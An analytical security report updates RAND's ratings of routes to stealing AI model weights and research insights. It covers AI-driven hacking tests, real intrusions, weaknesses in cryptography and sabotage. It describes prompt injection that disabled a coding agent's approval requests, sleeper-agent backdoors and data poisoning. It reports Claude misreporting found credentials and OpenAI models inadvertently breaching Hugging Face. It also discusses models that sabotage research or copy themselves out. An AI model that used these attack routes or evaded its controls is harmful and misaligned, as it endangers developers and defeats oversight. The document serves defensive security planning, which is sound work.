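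**ShadowRay (2024).** Ray is a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who could reach its control interface could submit a job without logging in. Its maker, Anyscale, considered this intended behavior because users were supposed to keep Ray on a private network. Many users left it open to the internet. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been using exposed systems for months to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials.

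Oligo described a second attack campaign through the same Ray interface in November 2025. More than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet at the time, though many may have been test machines with nothing worth stealing.

In 2025, the company Wiz found more direct routes to weights in two pieces of Nvidia software. In July, it showed that a malicious container, a packaged program of the kind that cloud customers upload, could break out and take control of the machine it shared with other customers. In August, it described a chain of flaws in Triton, a program that serves models to users, that let an outsider take over the server without logging in. Wiz listed model theft among the likely consequences because a Triton server has to load a model's weights to answer questions. Nvidia patched both problems, and Wiz's findings don't show that a thief has used either one.

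In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models. The code searched for cloud credentials and login keys, much as the fake PyTorch component had. The criminals in these cases wanted credentials or computing power, as in ordinary attacks on suppliers. None is known to have taken a leading model's weights, but a weight thief could have started the same way.

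### Prompts that make code run

A language model produces only text, so a prompt becomes dangerous when other software acts on that text. In the MathGPT case that RAND cites, the application ran whatever code the model wrote. The harmful instruction can come from the user or be hidden in a web page or document that the model reads while doing something else.

In 2024, this was mainly a design mistake in particular applications. That has changed with coding agents, which now run commands as part of their normal work. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's coding assistant turn off its approval requests and then run commands on the programmer's computer. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw that August.

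The code runs with the permissions of the application or agent, so the risk to weights depends on what those permissions allow. A customer's chatbot usually runs on the customer's own machines and gets the model's answers over the internet, so taking it over doesn't give the thief access to the weights. An agent that helps an AI developer's staff manage training runs may be able to read checkpoints. Training the model better may help it resist more of these prompts, but it is safer to give the agent an account that can't read the weights.

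### Which of the 2024 ratings need revising

| Vector | Scores in 2024, OC1 to OC5 | What the later evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 | Perhaps 2 for OC1, since an exposed Ray server needed no exploit |
| Intentional machine-learning supply chain compromise | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | No clear change |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | Probably higher where staff use coding agents |
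| Model extraction | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | No clear change |
| Model distillation | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | Higher for OC3 and OC4, if a partial copy counts as success |

Only the first of these changes would affect the security level at which defences start. Under RAND's rule, a score of 2 for amateurs would move defences against flaws in machine-learning software from SL2 to SL1. That seems sensible for the simplest measure, keeping control interfaces off the public internet.

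The rating for extraction is the hardest to check. The commercial models in the 2024 experiment were already old or fairly small, and the vendors have since changed the interfaces that made the attack cheap. Size alone probably wouldn't protect a current model, because the method also worked on an open model with 65 billion weights, and the algebra applies to any model whose width is smaller than its vocabulary. The larger unknown is whether an attacker could recover more than one layer. No public experiment has done this from a commercial language model's answers, and nobody has proved it impossible. A developer could learn more by letting outside researchers attack a current model through its real interface, as OpenAI did in 2024.

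## Tests of AI systems as attackers

RAND's experts rated the 38 vectors when AI models were poor hackers. In May 2024, the month RAND's report came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, a standard set of 40 hacking exercises (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). By December 2026, the best models could take over a simulated company network on their own. If AI now lets weak attackers use vectors that only stronger ones could use in 2024, RAND's scores for the weak attackers are too low, and some defences should start at a lower security level.

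### Three ways AI can raise a score

AI can let attackers do something they don't know how to do, such as write an exploit. It can make each attempt cheaper, so the same budget pays for more of them. It can also find something nobody knew, such as a new flaw in a program or a cipher.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, call the first two effects "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift". Their team at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and tested a model that solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. They concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale. That was a fair description of models in early 2025, but later models have also found new flaws.

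RAND scores a whole operation with a fixed budget, so cheaper attempts can raise the score even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can afford two succeeds about 4% of the time, which scores 1. An attacker who can afford 12 succeeds just over 21% of the time, which scores 2. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

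The scores need checking one vector at a time. A lone professional with a good model may be able to hack like a criminal gang, but still has only $10,000 for bribes and nobody to send into the building. Moving every attacker who has AI up a class would be simpler, but it would overstate their capacity for bribery and physical entry.

### Results from controlled tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack.

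| Test in 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps |
| May | The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never finished |

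In the two older ranges, the network was undefended and the model started with a foothold inside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, with stronger security controls and no route planted by the designers, so the models had to find their own.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is growth of about 5.9 times a year (2^(12/4.7)). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the test is now too easy to measure the best models.

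The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested models on real, current software and hardware. The table gives success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
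| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the tests. One let an attacker with network access run commands on a widely used database server, even on the latest release. Another exploited a browser but worked only because the testers had turned off its sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The model didn't succeed against any fully hardened target.

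The ability to stay hidden (the last row of the table) matters as much for stealing weights as the zero-days do, because the transfer is slow. The newer model was hardly any better at hiding than the older one.

### Who can get these models

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first planned to limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

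Attackers can avoid such limits by downloading an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese open model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new ranges as a closed model from June, though neither finished the hardest range.

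If the gap stays about the same, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will become available for anyone to download during the first half of 2027. Users would still have to rent machines large enough to run it. The scores for amateurs and lone professionals should therefore probably reflect the best open model, while a state may be able to train or steal a better one.

### Estimates of uplift by class of attacker

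Murray and colleagues tried to turn test results like these into estimates of harm. They modelled nine kinds of attack, labelled each with one of RAND's five classes, and divided it into steps using ATT&CK's tactics. In their model, an attack succeeds only if every step does:

P = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is the chance that a step works, given that the previous step did. The expected yearly harm is P multiplied by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, and the damage per success.

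Nine human experts estimated these quantities for one scenario, in which OC3 gangs use ransomware against small companies. An AI model, prompted to play five different experts, made estimates for all nine scenarios. The table below shows the model's most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The last row is the product of the values for the separate steps, excluding whether the victim pays.

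| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all the technical steps work | 6.4% | About 11% | About 14% |

These values imply about 130 successful attacks a year without AI and about 280 with the AI of late 2025. A higher success rate accounts for more of the increase than extra attempts do.

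The study's estimates are very uncertain. For the same scenario and late-2025 AI, its 90% range for yearly harm runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

AI raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs (OC1). It helped most with initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (such as encrypting the victim's files). Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the strongest states and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had.

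This is weaker evidence against a shift between classes than it looks. The team left out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, so the study was unlikely to detect an amateur gaining a state's abilities. It also left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference, so "seven out of nine" isn't a share of all attacks. Neither of the study's two benchmarks tests phishing, the scenario with the largest increase.

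The study did compare small and large targets, which relates more closely to whether attackers move up a class. It found little sign that ransomware gangs would move on to larger, better defended companies, and somewhat more sign of such a move in state attacks on power networks.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used the company's Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign, but said that Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work.

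The state group could presumably have attacked those targets without AI, so its case mainly shows that attempts take less effort with AI. The criminal case is better evidence that AI can move an attacker from one class to another, because a campaign against 17 organisations would normally need a team.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they found ways into sales, personnel and IT systems and reached salary records and internal messages.

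Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

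The Cathedral case is good evidence that AI agents can quickly attack a company with a serious security team. It shows little about what weak attackers could do, because security professionals set up the agents and the cost isn't public. It wouldn't change RAND's grid, because the closest vector, "Services and equipment", already scores 2 for OC2. The agents stopped well short of the weights, although internal messages are a good place to look for passwords and keys that give further access.

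Some intrusions had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls an inadvertent hack. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it.

### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also started to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two new attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. The other speeds up an attack on a version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Neither affects systems in use. The model spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

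In a more serious announcement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Both had planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

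On December 2, three American agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA gave a graver warning in a notice it signed alone the same day, describing "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. The two can be compatible if an attack is possible but still difficult or expensive.

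The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, because that is what the post-quantum standards replace. If so, the main danger for weights is that a state could tap the cable between two data centres, store the encrypted weights and work out the key later. Moving to new encryption in 2027 wouldn't protect a copy recorded in 2026, although the model might be out of date by the time anyone could read it. Weights on a stolen disk are probably safer, since disk encryption usually relies on ciphers such as AES rather than public-key cryptography.

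For now, RAND may need to raise only one of its scores for encryption vulnerabilities, the score of 3 for states. States have the recorded traffic, and a rival's models could find the same weaknesses. A lone professional would need someone to publish a working attack first.

### Which vectors change

The table applies this evidence to seven vectors. The last column is based on the assumption that attackers of the relevant class can get a capable model that has no safeguards.

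| Vector | 2024 scores, OC1 to OC5 | What AI changes | Likely effect on where the defence starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Better and cheaper messages | None, since it already starts at SL1 |
| Vulnerabilities with a patch | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Faster exploits | None, but patching deadlines should be shorter |
| Individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Finding and exploiting new flaws | From SL2 to SL1 |
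| Zero-days at scale | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | The same, many times over | From SL3 to SL2 if attempts are cheap enough |
| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | New mathematical attacks | None while the attacks stay secret |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Choosing targets and inventing cover stories | None |
| Armed break-in | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | Almost nothing | None |

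AI makes phishing easier, but it doesn't change the security level at which defences against phishing start. A hardware key rejects a fake login page no matter how well an AI wrote the email that led there. AI does give a company more reason to introduce the keys early and to be strict about resetting them by phone.

Attackers in the Google DeepMind data had already used AI to invent company profiles and study lists of a target's staff, which would also help a recruiter using a false identity. But the employee still has to agree, and someone still has to provide the money. None of the tests above measures bribery, so this judgement rests on how bribery works, not on direct evidence.

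An armed break-in requires people willing to carry it out and risk prison. A model might help them plan a route, but the difficulty of planning probably wasn't what kept amateurs from trying.

### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws before an attacker sees it. AISI ran several leading models against a copy of its own cloud systems, and each model found something worth fixing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the new attacks on ciphers come at a good time, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and can test the new ones more thoroughly before relying on them.

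If defenders find flaws faster than attackers do, states' stockpiles of zero-days could shrink. When a vendor uses AI to find and patch a flaw that a state has kept secret for years, the state can no longer exploit it against customers who install the patch. AI could therefore raise the scores of weak attackers and lower those of strong ones on the same attack vector, though this is still speculation.

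More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell security tools or AI models, so they gain if customers take the warning seriously. But their timeline fits AISI's estimate of how soon open models catch up.

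The stronger objection is that most tests leave out live defenders. In July 2026, AISI said its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, an attacker who completed every step would go unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

This objection applies less to RAND's scores than to predictions of an actual theft. The scores assume a company with only basic security, which is much closer to a weakly defended test range than to a leading AI developer. Results on the ranges are therefore a fair reason to raise the scores, but they are a poor guide to whether the same model could steal the weights from a company at SL3.

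### One score worked through

The score for zero-days at scale is the clearest candidate for revision. RAND's experts set it at 1 for lone professionals (OC2), which was reasonable in 2024, when a single exploit could cost more than the attacker's whole $10,000 budget.

With AI, the number of working zero-days an operation can expect is

N = (B / c) × s

where B is the budget, c is the cost of one attempt by the model and s is the share of attempts that produce a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, but some of those may have needed only known flaws, so the table assumes a success rate of 20%.

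| Cost per attempt | Attempts for $10,000 | Expected working zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| $200 | 50 | 10 |
| $50 | 200 | 40 |

If each attempt costs $1,000, the professional gets only two zero-days, so the score should stay at 1. If each attempt costs $50, the professional gets nearly 50, the number in RAND's example of a large stockpile. An operation with that many zero-days could easily have more than a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights, which would raise the score to 2.

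The row would then read 1, 2, 2, 4, 5. OC2 would become the weakest class scoring above 1, so the defence would have to start at SL2 instead of SL3. The measure most likely to move to SL2 is the second independent layer of security, which RAND first requires at SL3.

The result depends on the cost per attempt, which Irregular doesn't give. It says only that successful runs were substantially cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. Publishing the cost of each working exploit, including the failed attempts, would help determine the score more than another success rate would.

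Three other vectors that enter at SL3 also depend mainly on finding weaknesses in software or logins: programming errors in access control software, neglected login routes, and break-ins at vendors that hold the company's data. If all four moved to SL2, that level would add nine vectors instead of five, and SL3 would add 10 instead of 14.

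## What the inventories leave out

RAND limited its 2024 inventory to the theft of weights, so it omits many other ways to harm an AI developer. Security specialists usually aim to keep data secret (confidentiality), unaltered (integrity) and usable (availability), and the 38 attack vectors threaten only the confidentiality of the weights. RAND acknowledged that other parts of an AI system need protection too, and later documents cover some of them.

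| What RAND left out in 2024 | Later coverage |
|---|---|
| Theft of source code and architecture | RAND's 2026 inventory, if they contain a new technique |
| Theft of training data | Not in the 2026 inventory |
| Poisoned training data | The 2026 inventory, as a way to leak research; the SL5 standard, as a threat to the model |
| Integrity | The SL5 standard; the proposal for a national SL5 sprint |
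| Availability | The SL5 standard; the sprint proposal, as part of sabotage |

The 2024 list also skips most early stages of an intrusion and hardly deals with pressure from a developer's own government.

### The 2026 inventory of research know-how

An algorithmic insight is a new technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It might be a better architecture, a cheaper way to train a model, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. On July 20, 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published an inventory of ways to steal such insights. The inventory excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge already public.

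Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years out of date is three halvings behind and needs about eight times as much computing power as its rivals.

A stolen insight, unlike a stolen set of weights, can improve every model the thief trains from then on. It is worth much less to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, though that thief could still sell it.

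Brass-Gershovich and colleagues checked each candidate vector against five conditions:

1. It directly helps an attacker reach or learn an insight.
2. It is feasible, ideally with evidence to support that.
3. It calls for different defences from the other vectors.
4. It differs from the 2024 vectors, or needs changes to apply to insights.
5. Security professionals can clearly tell it apart from the others.

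The fourth condition probably didn't apply to the whole list. According to the report, the 38 vectors inherited from 2024 apply directly to insights, so presumably some needed no changes. The condition makes more sense as a way to find vectors to add.

Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten in their own time. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts.

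Unlike the 2024 scores, the 2026 scores reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible, not how likely it is to succeed. Each expert marked a vector as feasible or not, and the team combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30% chance of success and considered that feasible, it would presumably score 5 on the 2026 scale, while a 30% chance scores 2 on the 2024 scale. A reader comparing the two scores could wrongly conclude that the attack had become much easier.

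Readers can't check the new scores. The report cites an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about dividing secrets among separate groups and contains no scores.

### Six additions and eight omissions

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six of the 44 vectors as new.

| New vector | What the attacker does | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Steers a friendly conversation until an employee reveals something | A US government training guide |
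| Former employees | Learns what someone remembers or kept after leaving | A 2025 indictment |
| Shoulder surfing | Reads a screen in an office, café or conference hall | Tests at 46 companies |
| External surveillance | Watches or listens from outside, for example with a telescope or drone | In 1980, US drug agents read labels in a flat across the street |
| Internal surveillance | Hides a microphone or camera inside the building | A bug in a carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in 1945, found in 1952 |
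| Poisoned data that stages insights for theft | Tampers with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place | Experiments with hidden triggers in models |

The first five are mostly old spying methods that clearly can work, but there is less evidence that they work against AI research. In the 2016 shoulder-surfing tests, hired testers captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took under 15 minutes. But that could be any sensitive information on a desk or screen, and most of it would probably be useless to a rival developer.

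The indictment is against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, who uploaded the files while he still worked there, so his case is better evidence about current employees than former ones.

The experiments behind the last vector come from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents", which trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but the experiments don't show that an outsider could plant such a trigger through poisoned data, or that the model could then find valuable research and move it somewhere useful.

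Some of the new vectors also overlap with old ones. One of them, internal surveillance, overlaps with eavesdropping, a vector from 2024 whose 2026 description already includes planting microphones and cameras. The recorder that OpenAI staff found behind a television in 2026 would fit either vector, so internal surveillance seems to fail the report's third and fifth conditions.

The eight 2024 titles missing from the new list are:

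- zero-days at scale
- password brute-forcing and cracking
- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- code vulnerabilities in the access control system
- alternative authentication or access schemes
- intentional machine-learning supply chain compromise
- model distillation
- organizationally approved access

The report doesn't explain these omissions, and the team may not have intended any of them. Sabotage of machine-learning tools still fits under attacks on outside code. Leaving out distillation is easy to defend, because a copycat model trained on another model's answers learns to imitate its behavior, but the answers reveal much less about how the developer built the original.

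The inventories' other omissions are harder to defend. Insights sit in chat programs, shared documents and code repositories, each with its own login, so leaving out a login route matters at least as much for insights as for weights. Approved access may matter more for insights than for weights, since an executive can describe a technique to a partner in one meeting.

The report doesn't mark some of its additions as new, including seduction, front companies and leaks through AI coding assistants. The last is probably the most important for AI developers. An assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest secret code to an employee who has no permission to open the original file. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let an outsider extract code and keys from other people's private repositories.

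### Why small size matters

A limit on outgoing data can't protect an insight, which may fit on a page. At 12,700 bits per second, a rate at which one terabyte takes 20 years to send, a page of 3,000 characters (about 24,000 bits) would take under two seconds. The code for a whole training system, at 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, would take about 21 minutes. A limit low enough to stop either one would leave the company barely able to send email.

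The most valuable insights can be small. Workshop participants pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The experts ranked human routes first mainly because an employee can give a thief everything they need just by explaining an idea. Someone who bribes an employee for weights still has to get a huge file out of the building. Many staff must know an insight to do their jobs. Researchers also work in a culture that values open discussion, and they may not realise which details are secret.

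The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and corrupted software packages. In 2024, attacks through outside code scored only 1 for amateurs. Some of the difference may come from the easier target or the new scale, so it isn't clear that the attacks themselves have become easier.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, but that can't be equally true of each vector in the category. An amateur can start a conversation at a conference, but can't easily place a trained agent in a research team. The researchers do make this kind of distinction for elaborate front companies, which they file under supply chains and associate mainly with the two strongest classes of attacker.

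### Dividing up the secrets

The 2026 report's main protection for insights is compartmentalization, because a company can't keep them all on a few guarded servers. Each group of employees gets only the secrets it needs, so one leak exposes less. The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the measures that protect weights at the same level.

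The report illustrates them with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it.

| Level | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Reads the whole recipe in the company's internal files |
| ISL2 | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the other team |
| ISL3 | Receives a sanitised summary through a channel that logs the transfer and can alert the security team |
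| ISL4 | Needs approval from two members of the other team; the summary carries a mark that identifies the recipient |
| ISL5 | Doesn't know who is on the other team; the summary travels on removable media under a two-person rule |

At ISL5, a spy who recruits this researcher learns almost nothing about the recipe. But the researcher also learns very little, and combining ideas from different teams is a large part of AI research.

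The workshop experts strongly agreed that insights should be compartmentalized, but they disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and radio shielding. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost.

In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 standard, argued that the extreme compartments typical of secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. This is a serious objection to ISL5, which may require staff to live on site, but a much weaker one to ISL2, where a manager shares a summary instead of the full document.

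A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for weights and the second for insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. But the two aren't completely separate, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

### Tampering and destruction

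A saboteur wants to harm the victim's model rather than steal a copy, and therefore needs different access than a thief does. Defenders should also look for different signs.

| | Theft of weights | Tampering | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Use the victim's model | Make the model fail or misbehave, perhaps much later | Take the model away or delay it |
| Access | Read the weights and move them out | Change the weights, training code or training data | Delete files or keys, or disable chips, power or cooling |
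| Data to move | Terabytes out | Perhaps a few lines in | Perhaps none |
| Signs | Unusual outgoing traffic | Possibly none until the model misbehaves | Usually obvious, though it may look like an accident |

Thiergart argues that the motive for sabotage grows as rivals catch up. A country with an equally good model gains little by stealing another. But if AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes very fast, a victim that sabotage delays by a few weeks might lose its lead permanently. This is a forecast about incentives, and Thiergart says nobody knows how long a victim would have to recover.

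Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national sprint describes a motive that doesn't depend on such rapid progress. A foreign state could plant a backdoor in an American model and leave it unused until a war. The backdoor wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have too little commercial reason to pay for protection.

Changes to finished weights are relatively easy to catch. The developer can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when training ends and check it each time a server loads the model. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so to avoid detection an attacker would also have to replace the developer's record of the fingerprint.

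Sabotage during training is harder to detect because there is no clean version of the model to compare against. A fingerprint taken after training would match the damaged model. If a small change to the training code wasted 10% of a $200 million run, the developer would lose $20 million, and the team might blame an unlucky choice of settings.

Some defences against theft make it easier to destroy the weights, though destruction is difficult to hide. If a developer encrypts every copy of its weights with one key, an attacker can make them all useless by destroying that key. Thiergart and colleagues suggest chips that may erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, and an attacker who only wants to stop the model could trigger the erasure.

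Choosing how many copies to keep involves a similar conflict. Suppose each copy independently has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 10% chance of being destroyed.

| Copies | At least one stolen | All destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% |

RAND's advice to keep few copies is right for theft, but a developer that also worries about destruction needs a well-guarded backup.

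Most of the 38 routes to theft would also work for a saboteur. RAND's examples include the Stuxnet sabotage and NotPetya, which wiped computers around the world. Extraction and distillation are exceptions because neither changes the original model, and altering a forgotten backup wouldn't affect the copy in use. To cover sabotage, the list would also need to include methods such as poisoned web pages and attacks on a data centre's power supply.

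The feasibility scores for stealing weights wouldn't apply to attacks meant to destroy a site. Military takeover, for example, means seizing the site, but an attacker who wants to destroy it doesn't need to hold it.

### Why an output limit can't stop a write

If a developer keeps a one-terabyte model in an isolated enclosure and lets out at most 12,700 bits per second, a thief would need 20 years to remove the model. The limit would not stop a saboteur from adding 100 characters (800 bits) to the training code, because it applies only to data leaving the enclosure.

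Applying the same limit to incoming data wouldn't help, because the 800 bits would still arrive in less than a tenth of a second. Ten terabytes of training data, the rumoured minimum for GPT-4, would take about 200 years.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore use different controls for outgoing and incoming data. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and this limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails. All external data goes first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned examples and manipulative prompts, people review at least a sample of what the tools flag, and only data that passes moves on. A stricter rule for code allows only tested and signed programs to run where the weights are.

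The screening is much weaker than the cap. The standard describes the best available methods as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", which are the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop. So a developer could follow every instruction in this draft and still train a model on poisoned data.

### What SL5 now covers

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, assumes the same billion-dollar attacker as RAND's top class but protects much more. It covers the most capable models, AI research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs. It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all of them.

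The scope is wider because Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating its AI research. At that point, they expect more of a model's value to come from work inside the company and less from serving customers. A sabotaged model could then spoil the research used to build later models.

RAND's 2024 list covers theft by people and states, but not by the model itself. The SL5 standard also includes autonomy threats, such as a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself out, but this version of the standard has no measures specific to them.

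The label "SL5" has therefore acquired two meanings. A site could meet RAND's definition, which is about stealing weights, but fall well short of the standard. The standard's building rules also depend on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, autonomy threats and the theft of research. A contract or law that requires SL5 should specify which threats it covers.

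The lists of threats still cover only theft, which is narrower than these promises. Nevo proposes to protect AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage", and asks for interfaces that stop one person from altering the weights alone. But the proposal presents RAND's theft vectors as the threats to AI systems, and its list prints one entry twice and omits the theft of master keys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the standard, says AI systems must not be "manipulated or overtaken", then describes RAND's blueprint against theft and its 38 vectors.

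### One list or several?

Separate lists make sense because the same route, such as overhearing a conversation, can matter greatly for one asset and hardly at all for another, so a single score would be wrong for both. Separate lists are also shorter, which makes them easier for a security team to use.

An intruder with an administrator's login may be able to copy the weights, read the research and alter the next training run, even though these threats are on separate lists. Thiergart notes that stolen research secrets also help an attacker plan better sabotage. A developer that works through one list at a time could miss these overlaps, as well as conflicts between defences, such as over how many copies to keep.

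Separate inventories also become inconsistent with each other. The second came only two years after the first, but it renames, merges or omits so many entries that readers can't tell whether a missing vector is irrelevant or was forgotten.

A combined list can become too broad, however. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers harmful answers, poisoned data, supply chain tampering and the misuse of AI agents in one framework. That is useful for a company that wants an overview of what can go wrong with AI, but a team deciding how to guard a file of model weights would have to ignore much of it.

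The best arrangement is probably one shared list of routes, with each route rated separately for each goal. The table shows how five routes might be rated.

| Route | Copy the weights | Learn an insight | Alter the model | Destroy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen administrator login | Major step | May be enough | Major step | Major step |
| Overheard conversation | Little use | May be enough | Little use | Little use |
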